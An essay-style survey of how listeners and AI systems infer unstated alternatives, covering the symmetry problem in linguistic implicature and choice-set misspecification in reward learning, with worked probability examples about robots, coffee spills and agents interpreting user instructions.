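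The listener reaches the first conclusion by denying the negative sentence "I don't eat candy" and the second by denying the positive sentence "I floss". Since the two conversations have almost the same grammatical form, a rule about the form of alternatives is unlikely to give opposite results for them. Schwarz and Wagner mention a refinement by Tue Trinh that forbids dropping a negation when constructing an alternative. It would fix the first case by removing "I eat candy", but the second case requires dropping a negation.

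The listener seems to rely on knowing what is good for teeth. Avoiding candy and flossing both help, so a child who did either would have reason to mention it when asked that question, and no reason to mention eating candy or failing to floss. Von Fintel and Heim were looking for a routine reason why a speaker would not say the troublesome alternative. The question and facts about dental health provide one here, but Grice's maxims alone would not.

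Hirsch and Schwarz try to identify which features of the context matter. Without context, "Al only slept" suggests that he didn't run. But if Al's doctor told him to sleep and not to run, and someone asks which of these orders he obeyed, "Al only slept" conveys that he ran. The question makes "Al didn't run" one of the possible answers, and "only" rules it out.

Merely mentioning a negative sentence doesn't have this effect. If a speaker says that the robbers didn't steal the jewelry today, and that last week they only stole the books, listeners conclude that the jewelry wasn't stolen last week either. Hirsch and Schwarz explain that this is because no question has made "they didn't steal the jewelry" a possible answer. This may be why Fox and Katzir, who relied on examples of this kind, concluded that context had no effect.

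An agent could easily face a version of the doctor example. Suppose an administrator has asked it to compress the March logs and not to delete the April logs, and the agent asks the user which request to follow. If the user replies, "Just compress the March logs," the agent seems to be free to delete the April logs. Without the agent's question, the same words would suggest leaving the April logs alone. An agent that interpreted the instruction without considering the question would therefore get the wrong answer, and no limit on sentence length could correct it.

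### Conclusions that no short sentence expresses

Blocking works only where there is a short rival sentence. It can't stop a listener from taking "John called" to mean that both John and Mary called, because "John and Mary called" is more complex than "John called". It also can't stop an AI system from reading "Compress the March logs" as an instruction to compress the April logs too. Nor does it explain the sandwich results, since "the sandwich and the soup" is longer than "the sandwich".

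Hirsch and Schwarz acknowledge the gap and don't use blocking for sentences like "Al only cooked". They suggest that listeners who hear that sentence without context supply the question "What did Al do?" People normally understand this as a question about actions he took, so "Al cleaned" is a possible answer and "Al didn't clean" isn't. On this account, "Which logs should I compress?" would be the default question behind the March instruction, and every possible answer would name logs to compress. But Hirsch and Schwarz leave "some" and "all" to future research, because it isn't clear which question would separate "all" from "not all". For now, blocking covers the logical words and the default question covers the rest, and nobody has shown that either can explain the other's cases.

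The blocking rule also permits some strange conclusions. If a listener denied "Delete more than one of the old logs but not all of them", "Delete some of the old logs" would mean that either one log or all ten should be deleted. No short instruction means that, so the rule doesn't block it. Schwarz and Wagner generally answer that a listener must be able to work out which alternatives the speaker had in mind. They use this to explain why nobody can object to "I have a yellow bicycle" by saying "That's not true! You have a cheap bicycle." The objection would be fine if everyone knew that yellow bicycles were expensive. Without that knowledge, the listener has no reason to choose "expensive" over "cheap" as the unstated alternative.

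That answer doesn't cover all of Feinmann's examples. If someone asks "Has Julia murdered Jane?", the question makes murder relevant, and English has no equally simple verb for killing someone without murdering them. Blocking and context should both allow the answer "No, she killed her", but it sounds wrong. In Feinmann's Spanish example, *trotar* means to run slowly and, as far as Feinmann knows, Spanish has no verb for running quickly. Yet saying that someone is running (*está corriendo*) doesn't suggest that they aren't running slowly.

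"Some" can also seem to convey "all". A dinner guest asks what impression they made, and a friend replies, "Some thought you drank too much." The guest may well infer that everyone thought so. Schwarz and Wagner take the example from a 2009 paper by Bonnefon and colleagues, who explain the choice of "some" as politeness. Schwarz and Wagner argue that if tact prevents the friend from saying "everyone", the sentence with "everyone" is no longer available to block the inference. This seems plausible, but it requires a listener to know which sentences the speaker would be too polite to use. A user who tells an agent that "some of these paragraphs could be clearer" may be unhappy with all of them, particularly if the agent's reply will go to the person who wrote them.

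### Whether "optional" blocks "permitted"

"Going to confession is permitted" conveys that going is optional. If "optional" literally means "permitted but not required", the blocking rule forbids this inference, because "Going to confession is optional" expresses the same meaning in as few words. The rule would also forbid strengthening "permitted" to "required", so the sentence could convey only its literal meaning. Schwarz and Wagner raise this problem themselves.

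They answer that "optional" literally means something closer to "not required", and usually conveys "permitted" as an implicature. "Doing drugs is optional, and in fact it is required" is a contradiction, but "Doing drugs is optional, and in fact it is not permitted" is only odd, or "cheeky", as one informant called it. If "permitted" were part of the literal meaning of "optional", both sentences would be contradictions. Negation also supports this reading, because "Taking drugs is not optional" suggests, absurdly, that people have to take them. If "optional" meant "permitted but not required", the sentence could simply mean that drugs are forbidden.

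On this analysis, "optional" relates to "permitted" as "not all" does to "some". Both words can convey "allowed but not compulsory", but neither literally means it, so neither blocks the other. This does not help the complexity limit, because "optional" is still a one-word alternative that cancels out "required".

The argument is fairly good for "optional", but Schwarz and Wagner don't discuss Swanson's other two examples. One of them is "The heater sometimes squeaks", which conveys that it squeaks intermittently. Here the same test gives the opposite result. "The heater squeaks intermittently, and in fact it never squeaks" is a contradiction, so "sometimes" does seem to be part of what "intermittently" means. One could reply that "intermittently" also implies repeated stopping and starting, and so doesn't mean exactly "sometimes but not always". The rule requires an exact match, so the example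 would then not count against it. But few expressions match exactly, and the rule is hard to test if any small difference in meaning is enough to dismiss a counterexample.

### Replies from defenders of structure

*Revisiting the role of structural complexity in symmetry breaking* (Haslinger and Schmitt, 2025) defends a role for sentence structure but gives up much of Katzir's rule. In this account, alternatives can be of any complexity, and structure matters only once two symmetric alternatives cancel out. What counts then is similarity to the speaker's sentence rather than complexity as such. As Bobaljik and Schmitt state the test, an alternative that is more complex than the speaker's sentence drops out if another alternative is closer to that sentence. If the speaker says "some", for example, "some but not all" drops out because "all" is closer to "some".

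This account fits the detective example, because his two possible conclusions don't cancel out. It doesn't obviously help with the example of the players who were inside, since "all" and "outside" are each one substitution away. Haslinger and Schmitt conclude that the account is "not entirely successful", because in certain special cases relevance can break the tie after all. So both sides now accept that context sometimes determines which symmetric alternative is used, but they disagree about how often.

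Bobaljik and Schmitt use the German words for lions to argue that structure matters in choosing alternatives. *Löwin*, "lioness", has an extra suffix, so the complexity limit should have excluded it as an alternative to *Löwe*. Yet "No, a lion" is a good answer to "Is that a lioness?", while "No, a crocodile" sounds wrong as an answer to "Is that a female crocodile?" They argue that listeners consider small additions before large ones and stop before a symmetric pair appears. German has a feminine suffix for lions but no masculine one, so *Löwin* has no opposing alternative of the same size. The word for crocodile takes neither suffix, which leaves the longer phrases "female crocodile" and "male crocodile", and these cancel each other out. The pattern is reversed for cats, where the basic word *Katze* can convey a female because the form with a suffix, *Kater*, is the male one.

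The crocodile example is hard to explain by blocking. The question makes the animal's sex relevant and no single word means "male crocodile", so neither the rule nor the context explains why the reply fails. But Bobaljik and Schmitt note that "No, but it is a crocodile" does allow the inference, so the form of the answer matters, which their structural rule doesn't explain either.

### The problem cases compared

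In 2018, *The Symmetry Problem* compared the complexity limit, its atomicity version and the rational speech act model, and found that none of them handled every case. The table below adds the other two views and the newer examples. "Context" means that the blocking rule doesn't exclude the wrong conclusion, so context has to. The entries for concepts are partly extrapolated, because Buccola and colleagues call their proposal programmatic and haven't applied it to every case.

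One entry differs from the 2018 comparison, which counted "didn't do all" as a failure for the cost-based model. The model's prediction for this sentence depends on the costs. Suppose that John was equally likely to do none, part or all of the homework, that λ is 1, and that the speaker could have said "didn't do all", "didn't do any", "did some" or "did all". After "didn't do all", the listener's probability that John did part of it is 0.60 if negation has no cost and 0.45 if it has a cost of 1.

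| What people understand | Complexity limit | With atomicity | Concepts | Costs | Blocking and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" conveys "not all" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "John called" conveys that Mary didn't | Yes, if listeners may deny independent sentences | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Context |
| "Didn't do all" conveys "did some" | No | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the costs | Yes |
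| "Not full" conveys "not empty" | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Not tall" doesn't convey "not short" | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Context |
| "Some were inside" conveys "not all" | No | No | If "all" is more primitive than "outside" | Depends on the costs | Yes |
| "Permitted" conveys "optional" | No | No | If "optional" is a compound concept | No | If "optional" means "not required" |
| The detective hasn't concluded that Jed left some books | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
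| "I brush my teeth" conveys eating candy, or not flossing | No | No | No | Flossing only | Context |
| "Killed" doesn't convey "not murdered" | No | No | If "murder" is less primitive | No | No |

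## Fifth view: count what this person could have done

The first four views apply the same rules to every speaker of a language, while the fifth starts from what one particular person is able to do. Suppose somebody steers a robot arm with a joystick and spills most of a cup of coffee. They may have wanted to spill it, or they may have been unable to do any better. The alternatives here are actions, and the ones that count are those this person could have carried out.

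This view comes from reward learning, the study of how machines can infer people's goals from their behavior. Researchers in this field express a goal as a reward function, which scores each course of action by how well it serves the goal.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single formula for demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even a press of the off switch. In each case the person picks roughly the best option from a choice set, and the probability of picking option c is

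P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here r is the reward function, C is the choice set, and the sum covers every option c′ in C. This is the softmax rule from the third view, with the rationality parameter now written β. The new ingredient is ψ, the grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour. It is needed because one can score a robot's route but not a sentence or a button press. The system then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

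P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r)

The options the person didn't choose affect the result only through the sum. If another option would have served a goal much better, the sum for that goal is large, so the actual choice is unlikely under that goal and the goal becomes less probable.

| What the person does | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes the robot could take | The two routes | Itself |
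| Demonstrates a task | Every route they could have shown | Itself |
| Pushes the arm while it moves | Every push they could have given | The robot's route, bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping there or finishing the route |
| Gives an instruction | The instructions that suit the task | A random pick among the routes that comply |
| Writes a reward function for training | The reward functions they might have written | The routes that each would produce in training |

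When someone switches a robot off without stating their goals, the robot can still infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do, because the person could have left it alone. Jeon and colleagues add that the choice between kinds of feedback is also informative, since the person could have corrected the robot or talked to it instead.

Their example for language is "Do not go into the water". A robot could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have said so. They describe this version of their model as equivalent to the rational speech act model. It scores the speaker slightly differently, though, by what a literal-minded robot would do rather than what a listener would believe, and this makes a surprising difference to the log request.

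Suppose a folder holds ten logs, and the user is equally likely to want all of them deleted or to want some deleted and the rest kept. An outcome scores 1 if it meets the goal and 0 if not, β is 5, and there is no penalty for saying "some", "all" or "some but not all". A robot that picks at random among the 1,023 ways to delete "some" of the logs will almost never delete all ten. A user who wants to keep some logs can therefore safely say "some", and does so with probability 0.50. A user who wants them all deleted says it with probability 0.007. So when the robot hears "some", it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the user wanting to keep some logs, even though the model includes both symmetric alternatives and penalizes neither.

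This apparent solution to the symmetry problem depends on the random pick. If a literal-minded robot told to delete "some" were equally likely to delete everything or to leave something, the answer would drop back to 0.50. The difficult question is now what the user expects a literal-minded robot to do.

Jeon and colleagues warn that choice sets are risky when nobody has shown the person the options, because the system may get the set wrong. This can happen with a demonstration, where the system has to guess what else the person could have shown, whereas in a comparison the person sees both routes.

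Researchers accept the risk because demonstrations are informative. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same framework, and compares kinds of feedback when each is limited to five items. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible goals the most, because each one counts as better than many alternatives, while a comparison ranks one option above only one other. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best. So the main advantage of a demonstration depends on alternatives that the system only assumes the person had, and it disappears if that assumption is wrong.

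### Source code as a message

Wentworth (2020) takes the idea further in the blog post *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, which starts with a game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and can tell Bob only "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". If she says "red", Bob infers that she has the triangle, because she would have said "round" for the circle. "This is not a pipe" is true of all three objects, but the other two have better messages, so Bob infers that she has the square. He can work this out only because both players know the complete list of messages. If Alice could also say "My object is blue", Bob could no longer infer the square from the remark about the pipe.

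Wentworth suggests that an AI system should interpret instructions in this way, and should treat its own source code as one more message. The system would use the code as evidence of what its programmers meant, and would do what they meant where the two differed. If the original code and the system's model of its programmers were close enough to right, the system could correct the remaining errors in both. Wentworth calls the range of good enough starting points a "basin of convergence", and concedes that the idea solves almost none of the core problems of alignment. The discussion below the post includes a warning that a system which may override everything has no fixed assumptions to fall back on if it starts outside the basin.

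Like the coffee example, the proposal needs a choice set. Suppose a programmer means to delete logs older than 30 days but types 3. If the system assumes that the programmer chose the best of all the programs they could have typed, it must conclude that the 3 was deliberate, since typing 30 would have been hardly any more work. To recognise a slip, the system has to allow that the programmer never knowingly chose between 3 and 30.

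Inferring the intention may also be easier than acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that all six language models it examined internally represented what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish, but three still tended to respond to the literal content.

### The coffee cup

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) uses the coffee example to show what goes wrong when a robot misjudges somebody's abilities. The user wants the arm to carry the cup upright, but their best attempt with the joystick still spills 75% of the coffee. The robot initially considers "keep it upright" and "spill it" equally likely goals.

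Suppose the reward is the fraction of coffee kept for the "upright" goal and the fraction spilled for the "spill" goal, and β is 5. The demonstration then scores 0.25 for "upright" and 0.75 for "spill".

Suppose the robot assumes that the user could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The five exponentials are 1, 3.49, 12.18, 42.52 and 148.41, and they add up to 207.61 for either goal.

- P(75% spilled | upright) = 3.49 / 207.61 = 0.017
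- P(75% spilled | spill) = 42.52 / 207.61 = 0.205

With equal priors, the probability of "spill it" is 0.205 / (0.205 + 0.017), or 0.92.

In fact the user could only have spilled 75% or 100%. With that choice set the figures are quite different.

- P(75% spilled | upright) = 3.49 / (3.49 + 1) = 0.78
- P(75% spilled | spill) = 42.52 / (42.52 + 148.41) = 0.22

The same demonstration now gives "upright" a probability of 0.78. The table shows what happens in between.

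| Spills the robot counts as possible | "Keep it upright" | "Spill it" |
|---|---|---|
| 75% only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% and 100% (the true set) | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 50%, 75% and 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | 0.08 | 0.92 |

If the demonstration was the person's only option, the robot learns nothing, because they would have done the same whatever they wanted. In the third row, the robot learns nothing because two inferences cancel out. The user could have spilled only half, which suggests they wanted more spilled, but they could also have spilled everything, which suggests they wanted less. "All" and "some but not all" cancel out in much the same way when both count as alternatives to "some".

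More demonstrations don't help a robot that has the wrong set. If the robot considers all five options, each repeat of the 75% spill multiplies the odds in favour of "spill it" by 12, so the probability of "spill it" is over 0.99 after two demonstrations. Lowering β helps only a little. With β at 1, the robot still assigns "spill it" a probability of 0.62 after one demonstration, and Jonnavittula and Losey point out that it reaches the wrong conclusion for any β above zero.

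### Five ways to get the set wrong

What people notice limits their choices, as does what they can physically do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper, larger packet was on the shelf, but the shopper never noticed it. A robot that counts both packets as options will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

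Real shoppers seem to behave like this quite often. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan and colleagues (2021) studied households' choices of car insurance deductible, dropping economists' usual assumption that people choose from everything available. They found that more than three in four households' choices made sense only if the household had considered a limited set of options.

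Freedman and colleagues use the term "choice set misspecification" for a mismatch between the set of options the robot assumes the person had and the set the person really had. They divide it into five classes, each labeled with a letter and a number. A means that the person's real set contains the best option for their real goal, out of everything in either set, and B means that only the robot's assumed set contains it. The number shows how the two sets are related.

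| Class | The robot's set | Could the person do the best thing? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

There is no B1, because a set that only leaves things out can't contain an option that the person lacked.

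The regret figures come from simulations in four small grid worlds, where a robot had to reach a goal square and might cross lava on the way. For each class and each world, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own set, and the robot inferred the goal using the other set. Regret is how much worse the robot performed than it would have with the right set, so a negative number means using the wrong set helped.

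The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes about the choice set made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean in B3, 2.059, comes from a few disastrous cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In those cases the person's demonstration was the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot moved directly away from the true goal.

This can happen in the coffee example too. If the robot thinks the user could have spilled 75% or nothing, and overlooks the chance of spilling everything, it gives "spill it" a probability of 0.98. That is worse than the 0.92 it reaches with all five options, even though it has added only one impossible option instead of three. The possible full spill was the only evidence that the user was trying to keep coffee in the cup.

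A single extra option can badly mislead the robot. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, as people naturally would when they hear the word "goal". The robot's set also contained one route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person demonstrated a long route that crossed lava. The robot assumed that they had rejected the safer route, and it ended up with a regret of 0.666.

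Freedman and colleagues also prove that under some conditions these mistakes do no harm on average:

E[Regret(C_H, C_R)] = 0

where C_H is the person's set and C_R is the robot's. The theorem has two conditions. The person must give the same feedback whichever of the two sets they have, and any pair of sets must be as likely as the same pair swapped round. The proof is short. If using set X when the truth is Y costs the robot something, then using Y when the truth is X gains it exactly as much, and the two cases are equally likely. That is why the A1 and A2 figures in the table are mirror images.

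The theorem is correct but not very reassuring. The coffee example violates its first condition, since a user with better control would have kept the cup upright. A system that always errs in the same direction violates the second.

Based on these results, the researchers cautiously recommend that a robot assume a large choice set. This makes A2, where mistakes helped slightly, more likely, and B3 less likely, because a large set probably includes the person's poor options as well as the good ones. They acknowledge that randomly drawn choice sets are unrealistic.

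### The case for assuming too little

Jonnavittula and Losey cite that paper and recommend the opposite. They prove three results about a perfectly rational person whose demonstration is always in the robot's set.

1. A robot that overestimates the person's options is too confident about the goal, and one that underestimates them is not confident enough.
2. At worst, a robot that overestimates becomes certain of the wrong goal.
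3. At worst, a robot that underestimates learns nothing.

If these are the worst cases, underestimating is clearly safer, since a robot that has learned nothing can still ask or wait for more evidence.

A fourth result shows why it takes too long to learn the true set from the person's own demonstrations. People demonstrate what they want the robot to do, so they seldom show their worst options. Suppose someone with β at 5 can either tilt the mug or turn it right over, and the two differ by the full range of reward. There is at most a 29% chance of seeing the mug turned over even once in 50 demonstrations.

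So the robot has to generate the set itself. Jonnavittula and Losey start with what the person did and add only alternatives that are similar to it or simpler, a rule that resembles Katzir's limit on sentences. They propose three ways to find such alternatives. One adds small random errors to the person's movements. Another looks for a nearby route that takes fewer joystick commands, by choosing the inputs U that minimise

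‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁²

where ξ is the person's route, g(U) is the route that the inputs would produce, and λ sets how much simplicity matters. The third looks for a nearby route on which the person holds the joystick steadier. A lazier version of the coffee demonstration would probably spill more, so by comparison the real one looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright.

The researchers tested the rule with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to control an arm with seven joints. In one task they had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle but couldn't rotate the arm's hand. In the second they stacked a marker while the computer added noise to the arm's motion. In the third they carried coffee, and moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. A robot that assumed they could have done anything learned to copy their mistakes.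 One that added only random errors to the demonstrations did better in some respects but still missed much of what the students meant. The full rule gave the most accurate estimates of the goals and the lowest regret, and the students preferred it.

This is decent evidence that the rule works for people who can't do what they want. But the researchers designed each task to make the desired behaviour impossible to demonstrate, so underestimating people was bound to look good. The study doesn't show how the rule works for somebody who did exactly what they meant to do.

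### Why the papers disagree about confidence

The two papers also seem to contradict each other about how errors in the choice set affect a robot's confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that overestimating the choice set makes a robot overconfident. In the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, robots with too large a set (A2 and B2) tended to be underconfident, while leaving out options (A1) tended to make them overconfident. Both papers measure confidence by comparing the spread of the robot's beliefs with what it would be if the robot knew the true set.

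The answer depends largely on β. The proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational, so β is infinite and a goal is ruled out unless it makes the demonstration the best option in the set. Adding options can therefore rule out more goals but can never bring one back.

That argument fails if the user's action rules out every goal, as can happen in the coffee example. Suppose the user spills 75%, and the robot thinks they could have spilled 50%, 75% or 100%. A perfectly rational user would have spilled 50% if they wanted the cup upright and 100% if they wanted a spill, so neither goal explains 75%. For any finite β, the formula gives each goal a probability of exactly 0.50. A robot that knew the only real options were 75% and 100% would be almost certain the user wanted the cup upright. Overestimating what the user could do here makes the robot less confident than it should be, contrary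 to the first result.

The simulated robots in the other paper used graded probabilities, which make a different effect possible. Suppose the user could have spilled 75, 76, 77, 78, 79, 80 or 100%. With β at 5, the right probability for "upright" after a 75% spill is 0.65. A robot that counts only 75% and 100% gives it 0.78, so it underestimates what the user could have done and becomes overconfident. A user who is only roughly rational might have ended up with any of the near-identical spills whatever their goal, so a 75% spill is weaker evidence of the goal when those spills are counted. A perfectly rational user would never choose 76%, so the two probabilities would be the same. Paraphrases caused the same problem in the third view, where their number alone changed the meaning of "some".

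An effect like this may explain the overconfidence in class A1, though Freedman and colleagues report only the direction and don't give a cause. But it can't be the full explanation, because Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated imperfectly rational users in four environments that deliberately restricted what the users could do, and robots that overestimated what the users could do were still overconfident. So neither direction always holds, and the effect depends on which options the robot wrongly adds or leaves out.

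There is some reason to trust the graded version more. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) summarises proofs that inference is highly sensitive to errors if it assumes perfectly rational behaviour, but at least moderately robust if it uses the softmax rule. Neither version is robust to a mistake about how actions change the world. This is a problem for this view, because a robot that is wrong about what the joystick does will also be wrong about what its user could have done.

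### Better options and worse ones

The two sides of the argument over large and small sets agree on a fair amount. For a person who can't do what they want, the relevant mistakes are A1 and B2. Mean regret was 0.04 when the robot left out some of the person's options and 0.228 when it added options they lacked. The spread within each class was wide, but these figures, which come from the paper on the other side, support Jonnavittula and Losey's advice.

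B3 is so bad because the robot's set can lack the person's poor options, such as spilling the whole cup. The "similar or simpler" rule is designed to include them. So both papers are compatible with a more specific recommendation, that the system should count the worse things the person could have done but leave out the better things they couldn't.

The same distinction applies to instructions. Someone who asks an agent to "make this video smaller" may never have heard of bit rates. If the agent assumes they could have said "re-encode it at a lower bit rate", it may conclude that they don't want a lower bit rate, when that is probably what they need. A video editor who types the same words could have asked for that, so they may well want smaller dimensions.

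Larger sets of alternatives are more clearly useful to a speaker than to a listener. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), language models had to choose a clue that pointed to a position between two opposite concepts, and they did better when they compared more candidate clues. A speaker can discard a bad clue, but a listener who wrongly assumes the speaker had an option may draw the wrong conclusion when the speaker doesn't use it.

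Underestimating what people can do is also more harmful than the third result suggests. Suppose the user was an expert who could have spilled any amount. After a 75% spill, the robot should give "spill it" a probability of 0.92. But if it assumes the user could only have spilled 75% or 100%, it gives "upright" 0.78, so it becomes fairly confident of the wrong goal instead of learning nothing. The proof excludes this case because a perfectly rational expert who wanted a spill would have emptied the cup, but a real expert might stop at three quarters.

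Economists recently had to correct a similar mistake. A 2021 survey of methods for unknown choice sets held that analysts could safely use any subset of the options people really had. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set*, objected that this misstates a result of Daniel McFadden's from 1978. McFadden showed that one can estimate preferences from a reduced set D, but in general only with a correction:

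P(i | D) = exp(Vᵢ + ln π(D | i)) / Σ exp(Vⱼ + ln π(D | j))

Here Vᵢ is the value of option i to the person, the sum covers the options in D, and π(D | j) is the probability that the analyst would have ended up with D if the person had chosen j. The correction cancels out only if that probability is the same for every option in D, as when the analyst adds other options at random. *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2022) acknowledges that the survey's condition was wrong and requires the reduced set to be "symmetric" among its elements.

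A set built around the demonstration doesn't generally meet that requirement. For example, an extreme version of the "simpler" rule adds only worse spills. After a 75% spill it yields 75% and 100%, but after a 100% spill it yields only 100%. The correction then removes the 100% option from the sum, and the robot learns nothing. So treating those two options as a sample from a larger set can't justify the 0.78 for "upright". That figure rests on the assumption, which Jonnavittula and Losey make openly, that the user couldn't have done better. The inference is sound if that assumption is true, but otherwise being careful about set size won't fix it.

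### Finding out what somebody can do

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, in general, one cannot infer both a person's goals and the way they choose from their behaviour alone. For example, a clumsy person trying to keep the coffee in the cup and a skilled one trying to spill most of it can produce identical demonstrations, so a robot can't tell them apart by watching more carefully. It also needs an assumption or other data.

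One source of such data is behaviour whose goal is already known. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) gave people a known goal, collected a few pieces of feedback, and estimated β as the value that best fitted the feedback. This improved later inferences about unknown goals. When β can't be estimated this way, they advise assuming a low value, because a high one makes the robot overconfident in what it infers from people's mistakes.

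The same approach should work for choice sets. If the robot asks the user to carry a cup upright and the user still spills 75%, the robot learns about the user's control without being misled about their goals. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) sets up a similar problem in which one robot helps another. The helper knows its partner's goals but not its physical limits, such as restricted joints or speeds. It watches the partner work on several tasks, then must cooperate with it on a new one. The partner's limits stay the same across tasks, so the helper can reuse what it learns about them. A human partner would be harder, because people's limits change as they practice and get tired.

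Another strategy avoids the choice set almost entirely. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, study skilled people who have to use a restrictive interface, such as a joystick that moves only some of an arm's joints at a time. Their robot learns from the demonstrations how close each situation is to the finished task, without trying to explain why the person chose each movement. It then estimates the same for situations the person never visited and looks for a faster way to finish. On a real arm, this method completed a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds when the robot copied the demonstrations.

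The method assumes that the person reached the right end state, so it wouldn't help the user who spilled the coffee. It also treats slow or roundabout movement as a product of the interface. If the person had taken a longer route to keep the arm away from a child, nothing in this reward would make the robot do the same.

For ordinary instructions, the user's past choices may be the most practical evidence. Guevara (2026) proves in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* that an analyst can use people's past choices as their choice set and still estimate their preferences correctly, given enough people and enough past choices. Simulations suggest that five past choices per person may be enough. This is compatible with the finding that 50 demonstrations may fail to reveal somebody's worst option, because Guevara pools many people to estimate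 the preferences they share, while the robot has to work out what one person wants.

The proof requires the options, their features and the person's preferences to stay the same from one choice to the next, and in Guevara's simulations the method failed when the features changed. These conditions roughly hold for a commuter who picks a bus every morning, but not for a user who asks an agent to compress logs on Monday and rewrite a report on Tuesday. Past requests can still show which options a user knows about. If a user who has never mentioned encryption says "Compress the March logs", they may have left it out only because they don't know the agent can encrypt files.

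## Does silence in an instruction mean what it means in a statement?

A user might leave encryption out of a request for reasons other than not knowing about it. Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Add a button that exports each customer's name, email address and phone number to a spreadsheet." The user doesn't mention postal addresses because they don't want them in the file. They don't say who may use the button because it seems obvious that only staff who can already see customer records should have it. And they don't mention customers who have closed their accounts, whose records are still in the database, because they didn't think of them.

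The three omissions look the same, but the agent should handle each differently. It should leave out the postal addresses. It should limit the button to the right staff, as if the user had asked for that. The closed accounts are harder because the user has no wish about them yet, so the agent can only estimate what the user would say if asked.

### Where the standard derivation breaks down

The reasoning that leads from "some" to "not all" applies only to the postal addresses. It assumes that a cooperative user who wanted more would have said so, and that the user has a settled view on the matter. Both assumptions are reasonable here, because anyone listing the details they want in a spreadsheet has presumably thought about postal addresses, and adding them to the list would have taken two words.

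The first assumption fails for the restriction on who can use the button. A user who wants the restriction has a good reason not to mention it, since under Grice's maxims, speakers should give no more information than the exchange needs. An agent that applied the derivation anyway would conclude that the user wants everybody to be able to download customers' phone numbers. The second assumption fails for the closed accounts, because the user has no view about them to infer.

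Bayes' rule shows how much the agent can learn from each omission. Let w be the probability, before the request, that the user wants a certain detail, and let m be the probability that a user who wants it would leave it unsaid. If users never mention details they don't want, then

P(wants it | unsaid) = wm / (wm + 1 − w)

The figures below are invented but not unreasonable. For the closed accounts, "wants" means "would want, if asked".

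| Unsaid detail | w | m | Probability that the user wants it, given the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include postal addresses | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Limit the button to authorised staff | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Skip closed accounts | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The agent learns a lot from the silence about postal addresses and almost nothing from the other two. It is confident about the staff restriction only because it was confident beforehand. So an agent needs to know what the user could have said and have some idea of how likely the user was to say it. The choice set view comes closest to covering the closed accounts, because the user can't have rejected an option that never occurred to them.

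Statements leave things out for the same three reasons. Someone who says "I boiled the rice" doesn't mention water, and may never have noticed what brand of rice it was. But a statement is about something that has already happened, while an instruction is about something that doesn't exist yet. If a speaker says "John called" without having thought about Mary, Mary still either called or didn't, and the listener can leave the question open. The person who asked for the spreadsheet may have no wish about the closed accounts for the agent to discover, and the agent has to decide anyway, because the spreadsheet will either include them or not.

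### Cookies and bombs

A sentence about what somebody must do can convey a lot by what it leaves out. Schwarz and Wagner's example, "To get a cookie, you must first eat an apple", suggests that there are no other conditions. A listener who believed otherwise could object, "Wait, I thought I would also have to eat an orange!" They could also object that they thought they had to eat an orange or take a walk, or that they had to stay off their phone for an hour. Each objection sounds natural, so the sentence must suggest that none of these conditions applies, however long they take to state.

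This example also has limits that Schwarz and Wagner don't discuss. The parent's silence about oranges means that the child needn't eat one. But the parent also hasn't said that the child must swallow the apple, or that it mustn't come from a classmate's lunchbox, and no child could fairly conclude that spitting it out or taking a classmate's apple is fine. "You must eat an orange" and "You must swallow the apple" are about equally long and simple, so the listener has to tell the two omissions apart by knowing what people take for granted about eating apples.

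Their other example is about defusing a bomb. Someone asks exactly how to do it, and the answer is "One has to press some of the buttons." A third person who knows better can reply, "No! You also must not press all of them." That reply makes sense as a correction only if the answer suggested that pressing all of them was allowed.

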